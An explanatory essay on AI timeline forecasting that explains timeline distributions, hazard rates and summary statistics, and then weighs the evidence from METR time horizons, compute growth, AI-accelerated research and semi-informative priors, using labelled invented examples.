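# Reasoning and planning when AI timelines run from a few years to several centuries

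## What a timeline distribution says and how to read one

An AI timeline is a forecast of how long artificial intelligence will take to reach a stated level of ability, or to have a stated effect on the world. Researchers, governments and companies use these forecasts to decide what to work on and how soon it has to be ready. The two most common milestones are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means roughly human-level ability at most cognitive work, and transformative AI, which means AI that changes civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress.

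Serious estimates of when transformative AI will arrive run from the next year or two to several centuries away. Because nobody knows the date, careful forecasters give a probability to every possible date, and some probability to "never" if they think that possible. This set of probabilities is a timeline distribution. With a wide distribution, one person can believe without contradiction that transformative AI may well arrive by 2030 and that it may take several hundred years.

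Calling timelines "short" or "long" hides this width, and the words have also changed meaning. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord relays the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that "short" meant something like 10 to 20 years before ChatGPT, while many people with "long" timelines now expect human-level AI within 10 or 20 years.

### The threshold

A date is of little use until the forecaster has named the event. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts shows how much forecasts can depend on the wording. It asked about high-level machine intelligence, the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and about full automation of labour, the point at which people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*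 (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that, by the survey team's own method, high-level machine intelligence reaches a 50% probability in 2047 and full automation of labour in 2110.

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, and the definitions don't seem to explain a 63-year gap between the answers. Adamczewski treats the questions as two framings of one event and merges the answers. He also found signs that people have reported the task figure far more widely than the occupation figure, so some readers may have seen only the earlier answer, 2047.

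AI may also be able to do a job years before it actually does it. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He puts a 25% chance on AI actually doing half of knowledge-work jobs less than three years after AGI arrives, and 50% on less than ten. Someone worried about employment needs the date of the later event, while someone worried about what a company could do with the system in-house needs the date of the earlier one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) lists other events people have in mind when they talk about timelines, including AI taking over AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and everyone's death.

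*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that "AGI" is undefined until someone states the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score performance and what resources the system may use. It proves that a system can meet such a definition under one mix of tasks and fail it after an arbitrarily small change in the mix. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify a system as AGI, but it seems a smaller one for a forecaster. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers at the bottom can sensibly plan for being inside it, even though they will never agree on exactly when they entered.

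Precise thresholds also have drawbacks. A forecast of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs may depend on the last 1%, which people might reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons. Those reasons have little to do with why anyone wanted the forecast.

### Density, cumulative curve and hazard rate

Once the threshold is fixed, a forecaster can draw the distribution in three ways. The density curve shows how much probability falls on each year. The cumulative curve shows the chance that the event has happened by each date. It climbs from near zero and, if the forecaster gives some probability to the event never happening, levels off below 100%. The hazard rate shows the chance that the event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet.

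Write F(t) for the chance of arrival within t years and S(t) = 1 − F(t) for the chance of no arrival by then. The density f(t) is the slope of F(t), and the hazard is

h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

In the other direction, adding up (integrating) the hazard from now to t gives a total H(t), and S(t) = e^(−H(t)). Any one of the curves is therefore enough to work out the other two, but each makes different features easy to see.

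One example is the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is now a forecaster at the AI Futures Project. In January 2026 the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* showed his distribution for when AI will be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". According to Ord's essay for Forethought, the density peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His cumulative probability reached 10% in 2027, 50% in 2030 and 90% sometime after 2050. He and his co-authors have since moved their forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the chance of reaching the same threshold before 2028 at 35–65%.

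Ord also splits the January curve by US presidential term. The two right-hand columns below follow from his figures by arithmetic.

| Term | Arrival during the term | Arrival by its end | Arrival during the term, if not before |
|---|---|---|---|
| To January 2029 | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| 2029–2033 | 35% | 63% | 49% |
| 2033–2037 | 13% | 76% | 35% |
| All later terms | 24% | | |

From left to right, the columns of percentages show the density, the cumulative curve and the hazard, in coarse steps. The density falls from 35% to 13% after 2033, mostly because Kokotajlo had already assigned 63% of his probability to dates before January 2033, which left 37% for all later dates. Someone who accepted the curve and was still waiting in 2033 would therefore put the chance of arrival in the next four years at 13 out of 37, or about 35%. The lower density doesn't mean that Kokotajlo would have considered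 arrival in the mid-2030s unlikely if it hadn't happened by then. The yearly hazards are about 10%, 15% and 10%, counting the rest of the current term as three years.

One can read a cumulative curve by picking a year and reading off the probability, or by picking a probability and reading off the year. The two readings should agree, but survey respondents give different answers depending on which way they are asked. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents one way and the rest the other way, and Adamczewski gives the raw answers. When asked how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to become 50% likely, respondents gave a median answer of 20. When asked how likely it was within 20 years, they gave a median answer of 30%, and the median reached 50% only for the question about 40 years. The form of the question alone moved the 50% point by two decades, so surveys can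 be compared safely only if they asked in the same direction.

### Median, mode, mean, interval and tail

Forecasters seldom publish a whole probability distribution and instead report a few numbers that summarize it. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 50% likely. The mode is the most likely date, where the density curve peaks. The mean is the average of all possible dates, weighted by probability. The 80% interval runs from the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 10% likely to the date by which they think it is 90% likely, which leaves a 20% chance that arrival falls outside the interval. The tail is the probability assigned to dates far beyond the median.

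Timeline distributions usually have a long tail of late dates, because the event cannot happen before today but can come arbitrarily late. The mode therefore tends to come first, the median some years later, and the mean much later still, whereas on a symmetrical bell curve all three coincide.

Newspapers have confused the mode of a forecast with its median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. When the group published new forecasts, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror reported a delay. The AI Futures Project replied that the papers had compared the old mode with new figures based on medians. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI was 2028 in April 2025, and in January 2026 it was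 December 2030. That is a real delay of two to three years, but comparing 2027 with December 2030 suggests almost four.

The same post distinguishes the median of a forecasting model's results, taken over many runs with randomly drawn inputs, from the date the model produces when every input is set to its median value. The two dates are easy to confuse, and they sometimes differ a good deal.

Even a correctly labelled median can mislead. Ord thinks that almost everyone who heard "4 years" from Kokotajlo would take it as "between 3 and 5 years", when Kokotajlo's distribution gave a 10% chance of less than about a year and a 10% chance of more than 25. Ord also suspects that a fair amount of the public disagreement comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. People who fear or hope for a great deal from AI stress that it could come in a few years, while more cautious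 speakers stress that 10 to 20 years is more likely, and both statements can be true of the same distribution.

The mean has a different weakness, since the latest dates dominate it. In the AI Impacts survey, the median answer for when full automation of labour would become 50% likely was 70 years. The mean was about 784,000 years, because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. That is a mean across people, but the mean of one person's distribution behaves the same way. If a forecaster gives even a 1% chance to "never", the mean wait is infinite.

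### An invented example

A small model makes all this easier to calculate. Its numbers are invented for illustration and support no conclusions about the real prospects of AI. An imaginary forecaster divides her belief among three hypotheses about when transformative AI will arrive. Each hypothesis has a constant hazard, starting in January 2027.

- "Current methods suffice" gets 40% of her belief. If it is true, the hazard is 20% a year.
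- "Something is missing" gets 40%, with a hazard of 3% a year.
- "Very far off" gets 20%, with a hazard of 0.3% a year.

Under a constant hazard h, the chance of no arrival after t years is e^(−ht). (These are continuous rates, so "20% a year" works out at an 18% chance over a full year.) Weighting the hypotheses by her belief in them gives the chance of no arrival overall:

S(t) = 0.4e^(−0.2t) + 0.4e^(−0.03t) + 0.2e^(−0.003t)

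At the end of 2030, t = 4 and the three terms are 0.180, 0.355 and 0.198. They add up to 0.73, so the chance of arrival by then is 27%. The same formula gives a 10% point in early 2028, a median in mid-2039 and a 90% point near 2259. About 21% of the probability falls in 2100 or later. Her 80% interval is therefore about 231 years wide, even though each component is simple and none of the hypotheses is far-fetched.

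The two ends of this distribution come from different beliefs. The 27% by the end of 2030 comes mostly from "current methods suffice" (22 points), with hardly any from "very far off". The 21% that remains from 2100 on comes mostly from "very far off" (16 points), with practically none from "current methods suffice".

The forecaster's median year, 2039, falls in a gap between the medians of her individual hypotheses. The 50% point is in mid-2030 if current methods suffice, early 2050 if something is missing, and 2258 if the technology is very far off. She gives only an 8% chance to arrival in the five years from 2037 to 2041. Her mode is no better as a summary. Because the hazards are constant, the density is highest at the very start, so the most likely single year is 2027, with a chance of 8.5%.

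Her mean wait is 82 years. Under a constant hazard, the mean wait is one divided by the hazard, so the three hypotheses contribute 0.4 × 5, 0.4 × 33.3 and 0.2 × 333, or about 2, 13 and 67 years. About four fifths of the total comes from "very far off", the hypothesis she thinks least likely and whose hazard she is least able to estimate. If she lowered that hazard from 0.3% to 0.1% a year, the mean would rise to 215 years, while the median would rise by about four months.

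The median can also fail in the opposite way, staying the same while nearly everything else changes. A forecaster who assumed a constant hazard of about 5.5% a year would have the same median, to the month, as the forecaster with three hypotheses.

| Version | By end of 2030 | Median | 2100 or later | 90% point | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hypotheses | 27% | mid-2039 | 21% | 2259 | 82 years |
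| The same, with "very far off" at 0.1% a year | 27% | late 2039 | 23% | 2720 | 215 years |
| One constant hazard of 5.5% a year | 20% | mid-2039 | 2% | 2068 | 18 years |

If the first and last of these forecasters each reported only "2039", readers would think they agreed, even though one gives a fifth of her probability to the twenty-second century and beyond and the other gives almost none. Adamczewski recommends reporting the AI Impacts survey with two points on the cumulative curve instead of a single median year, and suggests 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. The forecaster with three hypotheses could similarly report "27% by the end of 2030, and 79% before 2100".

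## The case for arrival by 2030 and the objections to it

In the invented example, most of the probability of arrival before the end of 2030 came from one hypothesis, that current methods suffice. Forecasters who expect early arrival in the real world defend something close to that hypothesis. They cite the growing length of the tasks AI can complete, the growing money and computing power behind AI, and signs that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Below, "by 2030" means by the end of that year.

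### Extrapolating time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, publishes the best-known chart of AI progress. It measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks come from software engineering.

To get there, METR times people on each task and averages the successful attempts, or estimates a time where nobody succeeded. It then has the model attempt the tasks and records how often it succeeds. Finally it fits a logistic curve, which one can write as the chance of success on a task that takes people t hours:

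p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% horizon, because p is one half when t equals h, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where p is 0.8, is h × 4^(−1/b). METR evaluated Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives it a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the writer Ramez Naam, puts its 80% horizon at about 4 hours. Those two figures imply a b of about 1, so on this curve the model would finish a 64-hour task about one time in five.

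The extrapolation starts from the 16-hour time horizon. A working year is about 2,000 hours, 125 times as long, so reaching it takes 7 doublings. Reaching a thousand working years takes 17. According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, which is roughly every 7 months. The recent doubling time is nearer 4 months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The table projects forward from March 2026 at both rates and adds two cases in which the rate changes over time.

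| Length of each doubling | One working year | 1,000 working years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | spring 2030 | early 2036 |
| 4 months | mid-2028 | late 2031 |
| 4 months at first, each 10% shorter than the last | late 2027 | late 2028 |
| 4 months at first, each 10% longer than the last | spring 2029 | autumn 2039 |

If each doubling took 10% longer than the last, the slowdown would be hard to detect in a few years of noisy data, but it would move the longer threshold from 2028 to 2039. The shorter threshold, a working year, is much less sensitive. Horizons reach it by the end of 2030 if doublings average about eight months or less.

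Choosing the right threshold is harder than doing the arithmetic. A thousand working years is what 1,000 staff do in a year, which is closer to the scale of a large research programme. AI might not need a horizon that long to transform the economy, because organisations routinely split big projects into pieces that take one person a week. But deciding how to split the project, and noticing in month eight that the plan was wrong, is itself long work. Nobody has shown where between a week and a thousand years the threshold lies.

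The starting value is also uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had at the time, because it can only estimate a model's time horizon if the model fails enough of the harder tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, describes the suite as nearly saturated by February 2026. It then had 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR estimated that model's horizon at 12 hours, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours.

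Errors in the starting value have a limited effect on the dates, though. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, posted on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 up or down, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the dates in the table by five to eight months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

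METR's update of 20 November 2026 addressed the shortage of hard tasks with a new suite of much longer and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review. The models did badly at work that needed judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

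Those results bear on the most serious objection to the extrapolation, which concerns the kind of task METR can use. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, draws on METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones: a computer can score every task, no other agents interfere, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. If AI companies train their models mainly on problems with checkable answers, a suite of such problems will measure their progress where it is fastest. Witkin also thinks the human testers were too few and too closely connected to METR.

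Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects instead to the 50% bar, since few employers would accept work that fails half the time. This objection is weaker than it looks. Raising the bar for Mythos from 50% to 80% adds a delay of two doublings, or 8 to 14 months. Raising it to 99% adds about 6.6 doublings, or two to four years, if the curve holds that far out. That delay matters a good deal for a forecast about 2030 but little for one about the century. The delay implied by Witkin's objection can't be estimated this way, because the gap between tidy tasks and real ones might grow as tasks lengthen.

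However, doubters of the trend have a record of guessing too low. In January 2026 Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March she considered this much too conservative, even though she had known the suite's faults in detail when she made the forecast.

### Growth in money, computing power and researchers

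Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued in his March 2025 case for AGI by 2030 that AI has improved largely because companies keep giving it more computing power, money and researchers. All three have been growing much faster than the economy, but limits on chips, electricity, investment and trained people will stop this from continuing far beyond about 2030. If progress follows these inputs, the chance of AGI arriving in any given year is highest before their growth slows.

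A second invented forecaster, for example, doesn't know how much more input AGI needs, so she spreads her belief evenly over the next ten tenfold increases, at 10% each. If inputs grow tenfold a year from 2027 through 2030 and tenfold every five years after that, she has a 40% chance of arrival by 2030 and adds two percentage points each year afterward. Her hazard rate falls from 14% in 2030 (10 of the 70 points remaining) to about 3% in 2031 (2 of 60).

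How soon growth must slow depends partly on revenue, which pays for the computing power. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The world economy produces somewhat over $100 trillion a year. An industry with $100 billion of revenue would reach that size in about 3.3 years if it grew 8-fold a year, 4.5 years at 4.7-fold and 6 years at 3.2-fold, so growth has to slow well before then. The recent boom therefore supports Todd's date more than it undermines it, because faster growth would reach this limit sooner.

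The nearer limits are less clear. After seeing internal data at Anthropic in autumn 2026, METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data over the following 12 months. It also said that it wasn't confident and that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Together with the revenue arithmetic, this would put the general slowdown between 2028 and the early 2030s.

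Growth in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, could slow earlier. Companies could expand it much faster than their total budgets while it took up a small share of training, but they can't once it takes up a large share. If the recent four-month doublings came mostly from that expansion, the doubling time should drift back towards the older seven months.

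The main weakness of the input argument is that it gives the shape of the curve but not its height. Suppose the second forecaster comes to see an even chance that no amount of additional input of the present kind will ever produce AGI. Her probability of arrival by 2030 halves to 20%. Her hazard still drops sharply in 2031, from about 6% to just over 1%, so she would agree with Todd that the next few years are the likeliest for arrival but still think arrival in that period improbable. Someone who put 95% on "never by this route" would keep the same shape and have a 2% chance by 2030. Arguing for a high probability requires separate reasons to think the required input is within reach, and in practice those reasons are mostly trends like METR's.

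If AI systems can do research, companies can multiply their research staff, though not their electricity supply, by buying more chips. The slowdown may then come later than we would expect from the number of trained people.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Before 2026, outsiders could barely study whether this had started. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys and records of AI use, and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

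As a condition of access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

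The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI built by combining many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Based on all the evidence, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

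This estimate depends heavily on unreleased models. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the record of public models alone could still be read as a single jump at Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that an earlier estimate of 1.7 times, in the technical documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, did not include the newest models.

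The doubling may also be specific to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different choices of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. To explain that drop, METR suggests that the earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration was the company catching up. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI has measured a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of the index. That is 17% faster than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, which is far less than a doubling.

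METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it stresses how uncertain this is. It is confident that the speed-up doesn't come from faster growth in training compute. As Rodriguez summarizes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but would not explain why it has lasted. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. With the same 80% share, METR's low and high figures for the pace, 1.3 and 3, give multipliers of about 1.2 and 2.1.

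The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano interpret the evidence differently. According to Naam, they found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, which leaves open how much AI contributed. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't refute them, because companies also spend on experiments, staff and running AI agents. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that might settle the matter. There seems to be good public evidence that AI contributed something, but the 80% figure is an informed guess.

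Staff estimates are far higher, and METR gives them little weight. In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. Such claims can mean several things, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which discusses an earlier figure of 4 times, proposes a strict test. To pass, the AI would have to be as valuable to the company as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The writer thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models passed. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to run and for colleagues to decide what to try next.

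In a second report published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Rodriguez describes this threshold as the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

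### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

A single doubling of pace brings dates forward by a year or two. For the most dramatic forecasts, each improvement in AI must make the next one come faster, a process that researchers call recursive self-improvement. Economists model research with an equation that makes the condition clear. Let A stand for the quality of AI algorithms and R for the amount of research effort. The growth rate of A is then

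g = R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ describes how much extra progress comes from extra effort. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and compete for the same chips. The exponent β describes how much harder new improvements are to find as the easy ones run out. If AI does the research, effort grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes g = A^(λ−β) in suitable units. When λ is larger than β, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before. When β is larger, the initial speed-up fades, even though AI is doing all the work.

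In the bottom two rows of the earlier table, the date is 2028 if each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, and 2039 if each takes 10% more. If each doubling of the time horizon counts as one doubling of A, these cases correspond to a difference between λ and β of only about 0.15, in one direction or the other. Nobody yet knows either exponent for AI research well enough to say which is larger. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note on METR's website, introduces a paper that models the same question, whether the feedback can be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

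Mowshowitz argues that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also relays a projection by Todd, who extends Anthropic's internal figures to predict that its Claude models will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Both treat the feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, as strong. METR's own finding is more modest. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, with only some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part.

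There is a little direct evidence on how well AI finds improvements on its own. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a METR test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that a further 1% cost about $2,500 of human labour. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a highly tuned record. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. AI was better value for money than people only on small budgets, up to about $3,300 for the best model. People did better on larger budgets, where important research tends to happen. The test covered one narrow problem, and stronger models have come out since.

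OpenAI's staff similarly credited people with most of the key ideas behind two of the company's recent products, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one person who works on the first stage of training said that an AI agent had suggested important ones. If a shortage of ideas limits progress, extra labour to carry them out helps less and less, and λ is small. A shortage of computing power for experiments would have much the same effect.

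### Real work inside the companies

OpenAI has also measured how often its agents finish real research tasks without human help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to the November figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. Success varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

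Naam uses these data to argue against extrapolating from benchmarks. He finds that the agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after an adjustment in their favour for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. At Google the figure is about 9 minutes. Horizons inferred from capability scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. METR had expected some gap, because an expert in a particular codebase may work up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses as its human baseline. The gap Naam finds is three or four times that size. He also calculates that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

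If the gap stayed at 33 times, it would amount to five doublings and delay the dates by 20 to 35 months. Naam's disagreement with the people he criticises depends mainly on whether it stays there, and the answer from OpenAI's figures depends on the success rate used. Fitting METR's kind of curve to the two task lengths above gives a 50% horizon on real work of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, or one doubling every five months, which is not far from METR's recent trend. In the same fit, the 80% horizon hardly grew, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. This is a crude calculation from two points in each month, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of those points. Still, it fits the pattern Naam reports, in which agents are getting much better at sometimes finishing long tasks but only a little better at reliably finishing short ones.

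Figures from real work may look too low because researchers probably give models harder jobs as the models improve. OpenAI warns that such changes in the mix of tasks affect its numbers. METR's benchmark doesn't have this problem because METR chooses the tasks.

Even taken at face value, these data don't rule out arrival around 2030. Counting forward from October 2026 to a 2,000-hour working year gives the following dates.

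| Starting point on OpenAI's real work | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success, about 2.2 hours | early 2030 | mid-2032 |
| 80% success, about 16 minutes | early 2031 | spring 2034 |

At the much slower pace that the crude fit gives for 80% success, about one doubling every 19 months, AI would not reach the same threshold until about 2047.

### A probability for 2030

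For these trends to lead to transformative AI by 2030, three things have to happen. AI must learn to complete tidy, checkable projects of about a year, this ability must carry over to messy work in time, and the systems must then change the world in the time that remains. The table gives three sets of probabilities for these steps and multiplies the probabilities within each set. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and all of them are illustrative judgements.

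| Step | Cautious | Middle | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-long checkable projects by 2030 | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| The ability carries over to messy work in time | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| AI able to do most research by 2030 (the first two multiplied) | 12.5% | 35% | 67.5% |
| The world changes accordingly by 2030 | 30% | 60% | 85% |
| Transformative AI by 2030 (all three multiplied) | 4% | 21% | 57% |

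METR's trend gives the first step solid support, since horizons would reach a working year in time even at the older seven-month pace. For the second step, OpenAI's data fall on both sides of the deadline, and the results on METR tasks that called for judgement are a reason not to assume that the ability will carry over. The third step depends on how fast companies and governments would put such systems to use, which benchmarks don't measure. A strong feedback loop would raise all three numbers together, so a forecaster who expects one should use the numbers in the right-hand column or higher ones. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 implies higher ones.

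The public evidence is consistent with a probability of transformative AI by 2030 anywhere from about 5% to somewhat over 50%. Most of that spread comes from differing expectations about how well success on tidy tasks will carry over to messy ones. A probability of 1% is hard to reconcile with a trend that has held for seven years and an outside assessment that found one leading company moving at about twice its former speed. Defending 90% would require knowing that λ exceeds β and that reliability on messy work will soon start rising as fast as benchmark scores.

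## Why the same distribution can stretch over centuries

A forecaster who gives transformative AI a 21% chance by 2030, as in the middle column of the last table, still has 79% to assign. She could put nearly all of it in the 2030s and 2040s. To put a good share of it after 2100, she needs a reason, and forecasters usually offer one of four: people have tried to build AGI for 70 years and failed, some necessary discovery may be missing, AI progress may speed up further progress only slightly, or people may stop developing AI. These reasons stretch the distribution by very different amounts.

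### Seventy years of failure

Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report published by the funder Open Philanthropy in 2021, considers someone who has been isolated since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Each year she has learned only how much effort went into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He asks when she should expect it. His answer is a prior, a starting estimate that other evidence can then change.

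The simplest version treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p. Before the first trial, the forecaster spreads her belief over the possible values of p with a density proportional to (1 − p)^(N−2), which has an average of 1/N. A failed year multiplies that density by (1 − p), because failure is more likely when p is small. After n failures the exponent has grown from N − 2 to N + n − 2. This is the original formula with N + n in place of N, so the chance of success in the next year is

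1 / (N + n)

Suppose the first year had a 1 in 300 chance and 70 years have failed. The chance for the coming year is 1 in 370, and the chance of another failure is 369/370. If that year fails too, the next has a 370/371 chance of failing, and so on. When we multiply these fractions together, each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. The chance of no arrival after t more years is therefore

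S(t) = 369 / (369 + t)

The chance of arrival is 1.1% within the next four years, 10% within 41, 50% within 369 and 90% within 3,321. For large t, the chance that arrival takes longer than t years falls as 1/t, so slowly that the mean wait is infinite.

Most of the pessimism comes from the starting estimate of a 1 in 300 chance per year, which the 70 failures lowered only to 1 in 370. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points.

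| Chance in the first year | Chance in the coming year | 10% point | 50% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 72 | 8 years | 71 years |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 120 | 13 years | 119 years |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 19 years | 169 years |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 41 years | 369 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 119 years | 1,069 years |

The top row is Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to express complete ignorance about p. It roughly implies that something that has lasted 70 years will last another 70, a rule of thumb often called the Lindy effect. Davidson distrusts Laplace's rule because it implies that AI's founders had a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten, even though we know that ambitious research projects seldom finish so soon. The rule of thumb also fails for a building that has stood for one month, since we know that most buildings last much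 longer.

The failure to build AGI so far therefore supports, on its own, a median of about 70 years. Anyone who gets a median of several centuries from this model must have assumed from the start that AGI would take centuries. Davidson defends 1 in 300 by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and with inventions that transformed work and society. He favours a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 and admits that the choice is highly subjective. Counting from an earlier date makes little difference. When he counts from 5000 BC and gives ancient years less weight because technology advanced so slowly then, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls only from about 4% to 3%.

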